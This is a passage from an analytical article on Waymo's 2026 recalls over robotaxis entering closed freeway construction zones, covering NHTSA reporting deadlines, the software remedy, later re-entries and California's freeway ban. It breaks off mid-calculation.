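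Waymo had already reported that its cars could detect a hazard and still not stop for it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers Waymo's recall over flooded roads, states that a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" for water it might not be able to cross.

### Why seven cars failed on the same day

Waymo cars that run the same software and meet the same cones from the same angle are likely to make the same mistake, and they will repeat it until someone changes the software or keeps them away from the site. Human drivers differ in eyesight, habits and tiredness, so when one misreads a closure, the next usually does not.

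The dates support this explanation. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, or about one every three days. If they had happened independently and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one day would have seven or more would have been about three in a million. The rate was not steady, because the April restriction kept some cars off some freeways for part of that period, but that would hardly explain seven in one day. Something must have linked those seven entries, perhaps one confusing site that many cars passed, a recent change to the software, or several crews using a similar layout that night. Waymo has not said whether the seven cars entered at the same place.

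Cars running the same software can act differently at the same site because traffic changes what each one sees. A truck may hide half the cones from one car and none from the next. In the worked example with K at 100, a car enters if it estimates a 7 percent chance of a closure but stays out if it estimates 9 percent. Near such a threshold, a small difference in view can change whether a car enters, so some cars can drive past a closure correctly shortly before another enters it.

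For the same reason, successful trips are weak evidence that the fault is gone. A fleet can pass thousands of closures without trouble and then encounter a layout that many of its cars handle wrongly in one night. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that after the update had reached every driverless car, Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9.

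## How did Waymo decide on the recall, and what did it tell the regulator?

The Field Safety Committee restricted where the cars could drive, but a separate Safety Board decided on the recall. In the chronology Waymo sent to NHTSA, the board first appears on June 1, six weeks after the committee began meeting about Phoenix.

| Date (2026) | Step | Days since April 20 |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Committee begins a series of meetings on the six Phoenix entries | 0 |
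| May 19 | Committee meets about the seven Bay Area entries and restricts freeway driving again | 29 |
| June 1 | Safety Board reviews the issue and asks for more information | 42 |
| June 8 | Safety Board decides on a recall | 49 |
| June 12 | Waymo reports the defect to NHTSA | 53 |
| June 17 | NHTSA acknowledges the recall | 58 |

Waymo decided on the recall 49 days after the committee first met and 21 days after the Bay Area entries. The board had asked on June 1 how the cars performed around construction zones, and it decided within a week. Waymo has not explained what information the board still needed on June 1, or whether anyone told the board about the Phoenix entries in April. Perhaps the committee attributed the six Phoenix entries to a lack of information about closures, which it could handle by restricting routes, and changed its mind when cars began driving between cones on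 open freeways.

### The date of the report

Waymo appears to have reported the recall within the legal limit of five working days after the board's decision. NHTSA's acknowledgement dates the report Friday, June 12, the fourth working day. A website that republishes NHTSA's recall data lists the report as received on June 13, which would also be in time. However, the public version of the report has a submission date of June 17, and WIRED's *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They'll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones* gave that as the day of filing. Filing then would have broken the law, because June 17 was the seventh working day.

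The June 17 date probably belongs to a later version of the report. The amended form Waymo sent to NHTSA in July has July 2 in the same field, so the field evidently shows the date of each version. A short wait before publication is also normal. Before its school bus recall in December 2025, Waymo said the notice would appear on NHTSA's website in the days after it filed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Reuters and other outlets had reported the construction-zone recall by June 18, ten days after the decision. The recall was Waymo's second in just over a month.

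### When the five working days begin

*Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a manufacturer to report a defect within five working days after it or NHTSA determines that the defect is related to safety. The underlying statute, the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, similarly puts the duty on a manufacturer that learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it concerns safety. If the Safety Board's decision on June 8 was that determination, Waymo reported one working day before the deadline.

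NHTSA can count the time for reporting a defect from before the manufacturer decides on a recall. In its *Consent Order* with Hyundai, over engines that could stall, the agency counted from when a manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect. Hyundai had decided on one recall on September 2, 2015, and reported it on September 10. It decided on another on March 24, 2017, and reported it on March 31. Both reports came on the fifth working day after the decision, if Labor Day is left out. NHTSA still asserted that both recalls were late, along with other faults in the company's reporting. Hyundai disagreed but settled for a penalty of $140 million, with $54 million payable within 60 days and the rest partly deferred and partly set aside for safety work.

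For Waymo, the result under NHTSA's test depends on which meeting starts the clock.

| If Waymo knew or should have known by | Fifth working day | The June 12 report was |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | April 27 | 46 days late |
| May 19 | May 27 | 16 days late |
| June 1 | June 8 | 4 days late |
| June 8 | June 15 | 3 days early |

The case for April 20 is fairly weak. Waymo knew of six entries by then and was worried enough to restrict freeway driving, but it could reasonably have suspected a gap in its closure data rather than a defect in the cars.

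Waymo's timing is harder to defend from May 19, when the committee had 13 entries in two states and wanted the root causes found. Looking for the causes was sensible, but it would not have justified delaying the report. NHTSA's *Safety Recall Compendium* (2001), a guide for manufacturers, says a company can determine that a defect exists without knowing its cause, scope or remedy. Safety Research & Strategies reported that O. Kevin Vincent, then NHTSA's chief counsel, warned an industry audience that a manufacturer cannot delay a defect finding while the problem passes through several internal committees. At Waymo, the problem went from a committee to a board, which asked for more information before deciding.

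Twenty days is short, however, compared with the delays in cases that NHTSA has punished. A Ford committee met about faulty rearview cameras in May 2020, but the recall did not come until September, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Fines Ford $165M, Orders Overhaul of its Process for Issuing Recalls* (2024). NHTSA cited inaccurate and incomplete recall information, as well as the delay, when it announced the $165 million penalty. Ford's customers kept driving in the meantime, whereas Waymo had taken its driverless cars off freeways. The regulation makes no exception for that precaution, but the wait after May 19 probably exposed few people, if any, to the fault.

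Nobody appears to have publicly accused Waymo of reporting late. Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Waymo's response, objected that the cars had stayed in service after the first entry, not that the report was late. NHTSA has not publicly raised the matter either, but that is weak evidence that Waymo reported on time, because the agency opened its inquiry into the timing of Hyundai's recalls 20 months after the first of them.

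### What "voluntary" means

Waymo said in a public statement that it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations last month while making improvements", had "proactively notified state and federal regulators" and had decided to file "a voluntary software recall", according to Quartz (2026). The version sent to WIRED opened with the claim that Waymo was making roads safer where it operates, and did not mention the 13 entries into closed construction zones. Waymo did not say when it had notified the regulators, so NHTSA may have known about the problem before June 12.

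The June recall seems to be voluntary in the sense NHTSA uses in its booklet for car owners. No order preceded it, and in its chronology Waymo mentioned no federal investigation of robotaxis entering closed freeway construction zones.

Waymo had to recall the robotaxis once it decided that they had a safety defect, but it made that decision without being forced to. A manufacturer can also apply for an exemption by arguing that a defect is inconsequential to safety, and if it intends to apply, it must say so in its report to NHTSA. Waymo's report contains no such notice.

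Waymo has also described a recall as "voluntary" when it followed a federal investigation. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, and the company announced the recall that December, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The term is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure the company was under.

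Waymo might have been able to argue that the reporting regulation did not apply to this recall. The regulation covers vehicles and equipment that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer", according to the Code of Federal Regulations, and Waymo owns and operates every car in the recall. The argument probably would not have succeeded, since the statute's notification clause has no such limit and NHTSA has claimed authority over fully self-driving cars since 2016. Waymo filed under the regulation anyway and did not raise the point in its report.

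### What Waymo put on the form

A first report only has to identify the manufacturer and the affected products and describe the defect and its risk. The manufacturer may send the rest later, once it has confirmed the details. Waymo included a chronology and one sentence on the planned remedy, and promised to update the report after deploying the remedy.

The recall covers the automated driving system, which counts as equipment, rather than the Jaguar it is installed in. Waymo listed 3,871 systems as potentially involved and estimated that 100 percent had the defect. WIRED attributed this estimate to NHTSA, but the regulation requires the manufacturer to make it.

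The figure is 100 percent because all the recalled cars ran the same faulty software, so each had the fault even if it had never encountered a freeway construction zone. Waymo reported 13 entries into closed zones, so at most 13 of the 3,871 cars, or about one in 300, are known from the report to have driven into one. The others could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances, but the 100 percent figure doesn't measure how often those circumstances arise.

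The production dates, March 17, 2022, to May 19, 2026, cover when Waymo built the systems and do not mean that the fault had existed for four years. Waymo can change a system's software long after building it, and it did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025.

The end date also marks the start of the May pause, not a fix in production. In the field for describing how it had corrected the problem in production, Waymo wrote that new vehicles "operate using the latest scope of operation". A system built on May 20 could have had the same software and still fallen outside the recall, because Waymo would not have let it drive on a freeway.

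The chronology is less detailed than the regulation seems to require. A manufacturer is supposed to list the principal events behind its decision and summarise field reports and other information, "with their dates of receipt". Waymo gave the dates of the entries and meetings, but not when it learned of the entries. Anyone applying NHTSA's "knew or should have known" test would need those dates.

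The printed form confusingly shows "Do Not Drive Park Outside" beside "Consumer Advisories", and "Phased Recall" where the date of the owner letters would go, although Waymo had no owner letters to send. These phrases are almost certainly labels for options on the form. They also appear in the July version, which Waymo filed after returning cars to freeways, and NHTSA's letter contains no "do not drive" or "park outside" warning.

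### Was it the whole fleet?

Waymo limited the recall to freeway-capable 5th-generation systems, but WIRED wrote that it "appears to affect Waymo's entire US fleet", and InsideEVs called it "fleet-wide". WIRED also wrote that the 6th-generation cars were apparently not affected, which seems inconsistent with its first statement.

The claim is roughly right as a count, though. In its May recall over flooded roads, Waymo told NHTSA that the systems excluded from that recall were not used in vehicles capable of driverless operation. WIRED put that recall at 3,791 vehicles. The June recall had a narrower scope but covered 80 more. The fleet had presumably grown in between, but nearly all of Waymo's driverless cars must still have counted as freeway-capable, very likely including many in cities where it did not offer freeway rides.

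The phrase is more misleading if it suggests that Waymo withdrew the cars from service, since they kept running on city streets.

### What NHTSA's letter certifies

In its letter of June 17, NHTSA acknowledged that Waymo had notified it of a recall, repeated the main details and asked the company to check them against its records. The agency did not certify that Waymo had described the fault correctly, reported it on time or found a remedy that worked. NHTSA described the remedy as still under development, so WIRED reported that a software fix did not yet exist, but Waymo later said it had begun installing the fix on June 16.

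These letters are routine. According to an NHTSA report to Congress, the agency's Recall Management Division, which signed this one, processed 1,073 recalls in 2024, or about four every working day. Part of the letter is plainly standard text, since it reminds Waymo to submit copies of any letters it sends to owners.

The division does check for missing information. When Waymo reported the flooded-road defect in May without describing a final remedy, NHTSA told the company to file an amended report. It did not require one in June, when Waymo had at least outlined the planned software changes.

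According to the NHTSA guide, the manufacturer remains responsible for making sure that the remedy works. The agency can also return to the question later, as it did with the school bus recall. On November 6, 2026, it opened a recall query, an inquiry into an ongoing or completed recall, to find out whether that software fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the date Waymo gave for full deployment of the fix.

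The letter requires eight quarterly and three annual progress reports, a schedule that Congress introduced in 2021. The 2020 edition of the regulation required reports for only six quarters, or fewer if the manufacturer finished the repairs sooner. The first report is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter in which the company notifies purchasers, but Waymo had no purchasers to notify, so the starting point is unclear. If the quarter in which it began the update counts, the first report was due on July 30, 2026, and the annual reports will run into 2031.

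The required contents of the reports suit a recall in which owners bring in their cars over several years. The manufacturer must state how many vehicles it has repaired and how many it cannot reach, for example because they have been exported, stolen or scrapped. Waymo had finished its update by June 29, so its totals should hardly change from one report to the next. The Code of Federal Regulations does not require the reports to state whether repaired cars have entered closed lanes again.

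## What did the software remedy change?

Waymo sent NHTSA an amended report on July 2 that listed six changes in the finished remedy, four to the driving software and two to how Waymo runs the fleet. In the version NHTSA published in June, Waymo had promised only software that would keep cars out of construction zones and detect when a car was inside one, along with "additional operational protocols".

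| Change | Problem it addresses | Must the car detect the zone? |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Cars did not recognise the closure | This is the detection itself |
| Higher priority for construction zones over other hazards | Cars ranked the risks wrongly | Yes |
| Lower speed when the car may be in a zone | Cars kept driving at speed | Yes |
| Better response to emergency vehicles in a zone | Not part of the stated defect | Yes |
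| Operational changes for pre-planned zones | Cars drove onto closed freeways, as in Phoenix | Probably not |
| More remote assistance after an entry | Cars had to get out of the zone | Unclear |

The other software changes only help if the car recognizes the closure, so a single recognition failure can make all of them ineffective.

### Keeping cars out

Better recognition addresses the only fault Waymo described in Phoenix and one of the two it described in the Bay Area. Waymo did not tell NHTSA whether the new software reads signs better, follows lines of cones better, or both. The company's July statement, quoted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), mentioned "advanced scene recognition". That may mean the software now interprets signs, cones and machinery together, but a short promotional phrase is weak evidence for this.

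The change in priority addresses the other Bay Area fault. In the worked planner example, better recognition raises p, the estimated chance that the lane is closed, while the new priority raises K, the penalty for entering a closed lane, relative to the penalties for other hazards. Waymo wrote that the software would "more appropriately prioritize" construction zones, which still allows a car to cross the cones in an emergency when that is safer. It did not say how much the priority had changed. This is probably the hardest of the six changes to judge from outside, because an observer who sees a car stay in its lane can't tell which alternatives the software rejected.

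The operational changes for pre-planned zones best address the Phoenix entries, because Waymo can route its cars around a closure it knows about. Waymo may have begun some of this work in April. Riders would notice the new routing mainly as a detour. Waymo's *Freeway routes*, a help page for riders, says cars may avoid parts of a freeway "for reasons known ahead of time", such as heavy traffic, and may leave the freeway during a trip if conditions change.

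Such routing would have helped on May 18 only if Waymo could have known about the Bay Area work beforehand. The company called the Phoenix zones "pre-planned" but did not use that term for the Bay Area zones.

According to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*, Waymo said it was resuming freeway driving across its whole service area, "including areas with construction". Its cars would again drive beside closed lanes and depend on recognition and ranking to stay out of them.

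### Slowing down inside a zone

The speed reduction addresses the second part of the defect, that cars kept driving fast once inside a construction zone. Waymo gave no target speed. For example, slowing from 65 to 35 mph would cut a car's braking distance on dry pavement from about 200 feet to about 60 and reduce the energy it could carry into a collision by roughly 70 percent.

The new software slows the car when it detects that it "may be" in a construction zone, apparently without requiring certainty. This makes sense in an empty closed lane, where an unnecessary slowdown does little harm, but it is riskier if the lane is open. Traffic moving at 65 mph closes on a car doing 35 mph at 44 feet a second, so a truck 300 feet behind would reach the car in about seven seconds if the truck's driver did not react. Waymo had to set the threshold low enough to catch real closures without making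 cars brake for every cone on the shoulder, and it has not published that threshold.

Waymo said the new software "also contains" a better response to emergency vehicles. This change goes beyond the defect Waymo had reported, although it fits Elliot Slade's account of a highway patrol car chasing his robotaxi. Pulling over is harder in a construction zone because workers or machinery may be on the shoulder. The improvement applies only when the car detects that it may be in such a zone, so a car that has missed the closure would respond to a siren as it would elsewhere.

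### What remote assistance can do at freeway speed

Remote assistance works best when a car can wait. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops but occasionally requested a "confirmation check" first, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). A car at a dark signal can stay at the line until someone answers, but waiting there can still hold up traffic, and some of the taxis froze and caused jams.

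A car approaching a freeway closure has no such pause. If an agent took ten seconds to open a request, look at the camera images and reply, a car going 65 mph would travel about 950 feet in that time. The entire taper that closes a lane at that speed is 780 feet long. The agent therefore could not reliably stop a car that had just begun planning to enter the closure.

Waymo promised more remote assistance only for cars that have already entered a construction zone. A ten-second wait for that help is still long, since the burst of speed Slade described lasted about 20 seconds. A car that first slows to 25 mph covers about 370 feet in ten seconds, so the speed reduction should make remote help more useful. The agent could then suggest an exit or a place to stop, but still could not drive the car.

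Waymo's phrase in the July report, "More Remote Assistance capability", could mean extra staff, better tools or an automatic alert when a car's position matches a known closure. Such an alert would be especially valuable because it would not depend on the car noticing its mistake, but Waymo has not said whether it built one.

### The rollout and NHTSA's letter

Waymo began updating the cars on June 16, returned the first of them to freeways on June 25 and finished the update on June 29. For the last four days, some cars were driving on freeways while others in the fleet still had the old software. Waymo presumably sent only updated cars onto freeways, though it did not say so in its report. The fleet kept working on city streets throughout, so Waymo had up to nine days of city driving with the new software before any car returned to a freeway. That driving could reveal general problems with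 the update, but not how well it handled freeway closures.

NHTSA's letter of June 17 described the remedy as "currently under development", although the rollout had started the day before. The letter responded to a report dated June 12, when that description was presumably still accurate. Waymo updated its filing on July 2, three days after the last cars received the software.

The July report also covers newly built systems, which "receive the latest software release" and no longer rely only on limits to where they can drive.

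### Who returned to the freeways, and when

Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on June 25, but it did not announce this publicly until July 29, when it posted on X that it was gradually resuming freeway routes, "starting today in Phoenix". Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area would follow "soon". A spokesperson expected freeway service in the Bay Area and Los Angeles to resume within days, according to Barmann.

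The two dates are compatible if "freeway operations" in the July report meant cars driving without public riders. Waymo did not say who, if anyone, was in the cars from June 25, or in which cities they drove. However, it normally tests driverless cars on freeways before it offers the trips to customers, as it did with employees and their guests before the 2025 launch. In an August 4 post about Dallas, Waymo (2026) called driverless freeway testing "the final step before offering these routes to public riders". Waymo most likely repeated this step between June 25 and July 29.

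The July post gave that day as the start in Phoenix, and a Waymo spokesperson said "We are welcoming riders on freeways again" in a statement quoted in KFBK News Radio's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). Both suggest that customers had been off the freeways until then, though a few may have taken earlier trips without an announcement. If none did, customers were off the freeways for at least 71 days after May 19, compared with 37 days for Waymo's driverless cars.

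When freeway trips resumed, riders had to join an interest list in the app and wait for approval, and even then a car might take another route. Waymo had already limited access with an interest list before the recall. Starting in Phoenix may have been a more cautious choice. When freeway service began in November 2025, Waymo had 500 cars there, compared with 700 in Los Angeles and 1,000 in the Bay Area, according to CBT News' *Waymo launches first U.S. driverless freeway rides in major cities*. Starting with the smallest fleet would have limited the number of cars exposed to any remaining fault, although Waymo did not give that as its reason.

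Some coverage of the return was misleading. Barmann wrote that Waymo was "ending the recall" after six weeks, but the recall continued after rides resumed, and Waymo must still send NHTSA progress reports for years. He also dated the announcement to Thursday, July 30, a day late. KFBK News Radio reported that the May pause followed a finding by regulators, but according to Waymo's chronology, the company's own Field Safety Committee imposed it.

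### How Waymo approves new software

Waymo described its approval process in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Before Waymo launches a new software version or adds new roads or conditions, it sets performance criteria for the system to meet. These are mostly rates, such as how often a certain kind of event occurs, and they "focus greatest attention on events of higher predicted severity". The criteria vary with the place, the vehicle and the use. Waymo approves a release when it judges that the system creates no unreasonable risk in the new conditions, and it continues to monitor the software afterwards. Issues that need senior managers' attention go to the Safety Board, which decided on this recall.

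The severity of the entries into closed zones could be difficult to score because it depends on what Waymo assumes is behind the cones. None of the entries is known to have caused an injury, and a simulation of a car in an empty closed lane might predict little harm. If the simulation includes a road crew around the next bend, the same mistake could be among the worst the car can make.

Waymo bases an approval on evidence from simulation, closed courses and public roads, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). In simulation, engineers could rerun a past entry with the new software, then move the cones or add a truck. On a closed course, they could drive at full speed toward real cones without endangering a crew. Tests on public roads could expose the car to layouts that nobody thought to test, with a trained person in the driver's seat to take over if it makes a mistake.

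One of Waymo's published testing methods seems poorly suited to this problem. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) covers urgent situations in which another road user acts unexpectedly and the car has to avoid or soften a collision. A row of cones doesn't create that kind of situation. If a truck cuts in and the car avoids it by driving through the cones, a test that checks only for a collision could even count that as a success. However, Waymo presents the method as one of many, and its ride service did not include freeways when it published the paper. Waymo may well have added other tests since.

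In a September 2026 post about its fleet's overall safety record, Waymo wrote that its driving system undergoes "a formal safety review" before deployment on public roads, and linked to a paper on its acceptance criteria. The post did not discuss the recall.

### What Waymo disclosed about testing this update

Waymo published almost nothing about how it tested the construction-zone update. Its July report included no test results, number of closures passed or target the software had to meet. NHTSA's form has a field for how the remedy differs from the recalled version, but none for how well the remedy performed. In July, Waymo said only that it had designed the updates to improve performance around freeway construction zones.

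The first cars received new software 28 days after the Field Safety Committee asked for the root causes on May 19, though some of the work may have begun after the Phoenix entries in April. Four weeks is enough time to rerun the 13 known entries many times in simulation, and Waymo probably did so. Passing those tests would show that the new software handled those sites, but it would be weaker evidence of how the software would handle layouts that no Waymo car had yet encountered.

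Road testing for such a rare mistake takes many closures. Suppose the old software wrongly entered one in every 10,000 freeway closures it passed, which is an invented figure. Without a fix, the cars would still have about a 37 percent chance of passing the next 10,000 closures without entering one. Waymo would need about 30,000 passes in a row without an entry to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen. This assumes that the passes are independent, which is doubtful when seven cars can make the same mistake in one day.

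Waymo has not said how many closures its cars passed between June 25 and July 29. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company announced another recall over closed freeway lanes in November, so either its summer tests missed a remaining weakness or it had judged the remaining risk acceptable.

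## Did the remedy work?

The June remedy did not stop Waymo's cars from entering closed freeway lanes. They did so at least 11 more times between October 1 and November 9, 2026, although every driverless car had received the new software by the end of June. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo filed another recall. The remedy may still have made entries rarer, but Waymo has not published how many closures the cars passed without trouble, which we would need to know to tell.

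### The autumn entries

Waymo's Part 573 report for the new recall, number 26E086, is the main source on the cars' entries into closed freeway construction zones. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes parts of it. Waymo reported eight incidents up to November 6, when it made an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". It reported three more cars in coned-off lanes on November 9. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) separately gave dates for two incidents in the Bay Area.

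| Date (2026) | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame | DMV |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass Highway Patrol vehicles slowing traffic in San Francisco | DMV |
| November 6 | Waymo updates its software | Waymo |
| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones | Waymo |
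| November 11 | The DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from California freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides everywhere | DMV and Waymo |
| November 19 | Waymo files two recalls | Waymo |

Reducing "exposure" to closed lanes probably means sending fewer cars near them by changing routes or maps. Waymo had tried something similar in April by improving its information about closures, but four weeks later seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area. It happened again on November 9, three days after the November update. Some cars may not have had the update by then, since the June software took 13 days to reach the whole fleet, or that day's closures may have been missing from Waymo's data.

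### Burlingame and the traffic break

The three cars entered the Burlingame closure on November 5, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Burlingame is just south of San Francisco's airport, on the same freeway as Elliot Slade's ride in May. Neither the DMV nor Waymo has said how the cars got into the closure, how fast they went or whether they carried passengers. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

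The next day, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco came up behind Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to give a crew time to clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo tried to pass anyway, and Rivers reported that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Video of the attempt spread widely on social media.

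A traffic break has no cones or signs, and a map is unlikely to show it. The software has to work out from the patrol cars' movements that it must stay behind them. Hogan was confused by a traffic break the first time but slowed down anyway, because a police car swerving ahead with its lights on is a signal not to pass. Hogan also warns that a car that gets through would be driving on a road that workers or police believe is empty.

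The Highway 280 incident is weak evidence about whether the June remedy worked. Waymo had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles only inside construction zones, and the car was apparently on an open freeway. The Burlingame entries much more closely resemble the defect Waymo had said it was fixing.

### Matching the DMV's events to Waymo's

The DMV and Waymo both describe three cars entering a closure together, but the DMV dates this to November 5 and Waymo to November 9, so these are probably two events. Rivers also places the Burlingame entries a day before the traffic break, which fits the DMV's date. The Burlingame cars would then be three of the eight incidents Waymo listed up to November 6.

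KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday, November 17, put the Burlingame entries "last week", which fits November 9 but not November 5. However, it put the traffic break in the same week, and that happened on November 6, so KQED may have been repeating a DMV statement from some days earlier. The date matters because if the cars entered on November 9, they did so after Waymo's November 6 update, its latest attempt to keep cars away from closed lanes.

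At least four of the eight incidents have no known place or exact date, even if Waymo counted the traffic break as one of them. It may have, since the list ends on the day of the traffic break and Rivers discusses it under the closed-lane recall. But most people wouldn't call police cars holding back traffic a closed lane, and if Waymo left the traffic break out, the number rises to five.

The location of the November 9 entries is also unknown. Groveman did not mention them when he explained an order that the DMV issued two days after them. They may have happened outside California, or the DMV may not have heard about them yet.

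Even the number of cars that entered closed lanes in the autumn is slightly uncertain. It is 11 if Waymo counted each car as a separate event, as it did in June, but higher if it counted the three Burlingame cars as one incident.

### What the DMV ordered

The DMV regulates Waymo through permits. California requires separate ones for testing self-driving cars with a driver, testing them without one, and deploying them for public use. The DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo keeps both permits but can't use them on any freeway in the state, and its ride service continues on surface streets. The DMV can also suspend permits entirely, as it did in October 2023 with the same two kinds held by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. That suspension took Cruise's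 driverless cars off every public road in California.

Groveman said the department had found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones where there were workers, vehicles and equipment. This finding presumably justified the DMV in making its order effective the day it was imposed. The finding did not depend on anyone having been hurt. Groveman also cited the traffic break as a contributing incident, but the finding concerns construction zones.

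The DMV stressed that the new entries came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the incidents of May 18. Groveman did not say whose restrictions these were, but he probably meant Waymo's own May pause and June software. If so, the order was partly a judgement on the remedy.

To have the restrictions lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their scope of operation. The DMV will then review the corrective measures and decide whether freeway driving can resume. It has not published a deadline or a specific standard, such as a maximum rate of entries into closed construction zones. The requirement is still a large change from July, when Waymo appears to have decided for itself that the cars were ready to return. It also covers more than the recall does,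 so fixing only how the cars handle closed lanes would not be enough.

### The November pause

Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets on November 11, the day of the order. The order required this in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, but Waymo chose to pause rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin and can resume them there without the DMV's consent. News outlets reported both the order and the pause on November 17. Hogan's November 21 article says only that the pause began on "Wednesday", which readers could mistake for November 18.

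Waymo told ABC News that it was "continuing freeway testing with trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel". The DMV's order seems to allow this in California. MyNewsLA and ABC News both report that the ban covers only driverless vehicles, which fits the two permits the DMV restricted. KQED described the order more broadly, as stopping Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous vehicles on freeways.

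A specialist can brake or steer as soon as the car heads for the cones. Engineers then have a recording of the mistake and can simulate what the car would have done if the specialist had not intervened. The drawback is that test cars may need many nights to pass enough closures. Suppose Waymo needed 30,000 closures without an entry to be confident in a fix, as in the earlier example of a car that wrongly enters one closure in 10,000. A hundred test cars that each passed ten closures a night would need 30 nights. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why a careful return could take weeks even after Waymo has written the software.

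### The two recalls of November 19

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on November 19 and announced them the next day. Each covers 4,488 vehicles with 5th- and 6th-generation systems, apparently the entire driverless fleet, according to Rivers. The recalls concern different faults and had reached different stages, though Hogan treats them as one.

| | Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | Manual traffic control |
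|---|---|---|
| Fault | The car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it | The car may not stay stopped for police hand signals |
| Collisions reported | None | One |
| Remedy at the time of filing | Still in development; no driverless freeway driving in the meantime | Software update, completed on November 6 |

Claims Journal reported that the manual-traffic-control recall followed a collision in which a Waymo was obeying an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Presumably the officer had signalled the car to wait, and it moved off when it could no longer see the signal, whereas a human driver would have remembered the instruction. Similarly, a car could keep driving through a closed lane if the software loses track of the cones it has just crossed.

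Waymo finished this update on the day it released the one meant to reduce exposure to closed lanes, and both may have been part of the same release. It made both changes 13 days before it reported a safety defect. If Waymo met the reporting limit of five working days, it decided on the recalls no earlier than November 12, the day after the DMV's order. Koopman had asked in June why Waymo's quick fixes were not recalls from the start, and whether the company was at least reporting them to NHTSA. The same questions apply to the November updates, though Waymo may have told NHTSA about them informally.

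The closed-lane recall still had no final remedy when Rivers reported on November 30. Keeping the cars off freeways removes the immediate danger but doesn't correct the software.

Waymo called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as it moves into more complex driving environments, in a statement Wilkins quoted. It said the closed-lane recall concerned unusual circumstances and cited its crash statistics as evidence that its cars make roads safer. It also said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. None of this explains why cars with the June software entered closed lanes.

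### Did the remedy fail?

NHTSA summarised the June remedy as software that would detect when a car was in a construction zone and avoid entering one. Cars with that software, or a later version, subsequently entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

The wording of the two recalls also suggests that part of the original fault survived. In the amended June report published by NHTSA, Waymo blamed poor recognition of construction zones, incorrect ranking of other freeway hazards, or both. Wilkins quotes the November report as saying "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. (He attributes the phrase to the DMV but links to Waymo's report to NHTSA.) Both reports mention recognition, but the November phrase doesn't mention the ranking of other hazards, so Waymo may have corrected the ranking in June. A few quoted words are thin evidence for this, however, since "failing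 to avoid" could describe a car that saw the closure and ranked it too low.

Koopman's criticism from June looks stronger after the autumn. He argued that the failure of Waymo's earlier quick fixes cast doubt on how the company validated them. He also asked whether the problem was a side effect of a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which engineers train one model to turn sensor data directly into driving. Retraining such a model to avoid cones can change how it drives in other situations. Waymo's filings don't settle Koopman's question.

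Waymo's cars may have stopped entering closed freeways by ramp. No report of the autumn entries mentions a car driving past ramp-closure signs onto an empty freeway, as happened in Phoenix, and the November 9 cars drove into lanes marked with cones. The June remedy was also most likely to prevent ramp entries, since rerouting is enough to avoid them. Many of the incidents remain undescribed, though, and could include a ramp entry.

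### Did it make entries rarer?

A simple comparison of dates gives opposite answers depending on where the count starts.

| Period counted | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the weeks in which Waymo listed entries | 13 in 38 days, or one every 2.9 days | 11 in 40 days, or one every 3.6 days |
| From the start or return of public freeway rides | 13 in 188 days, or one every 14 days | 11 in 104 days, or one every 9 days |

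The rate fell by about a fifth under the first method but rose by about half under the second. Neither method accounts for how much the cars drove on freeways, which must have varied a great deal. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, at first only for approved riders, while the number of recalled vehicles grew from 3,871 in June to 4,488 in November.

The better measure is the number of entries per closure passed. If the cars passed N₁ freeway closures before the remedy and N₂ after it, the ratio of the new rate to the old one is

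(11 / N₂) ÷ (13 / N₁)

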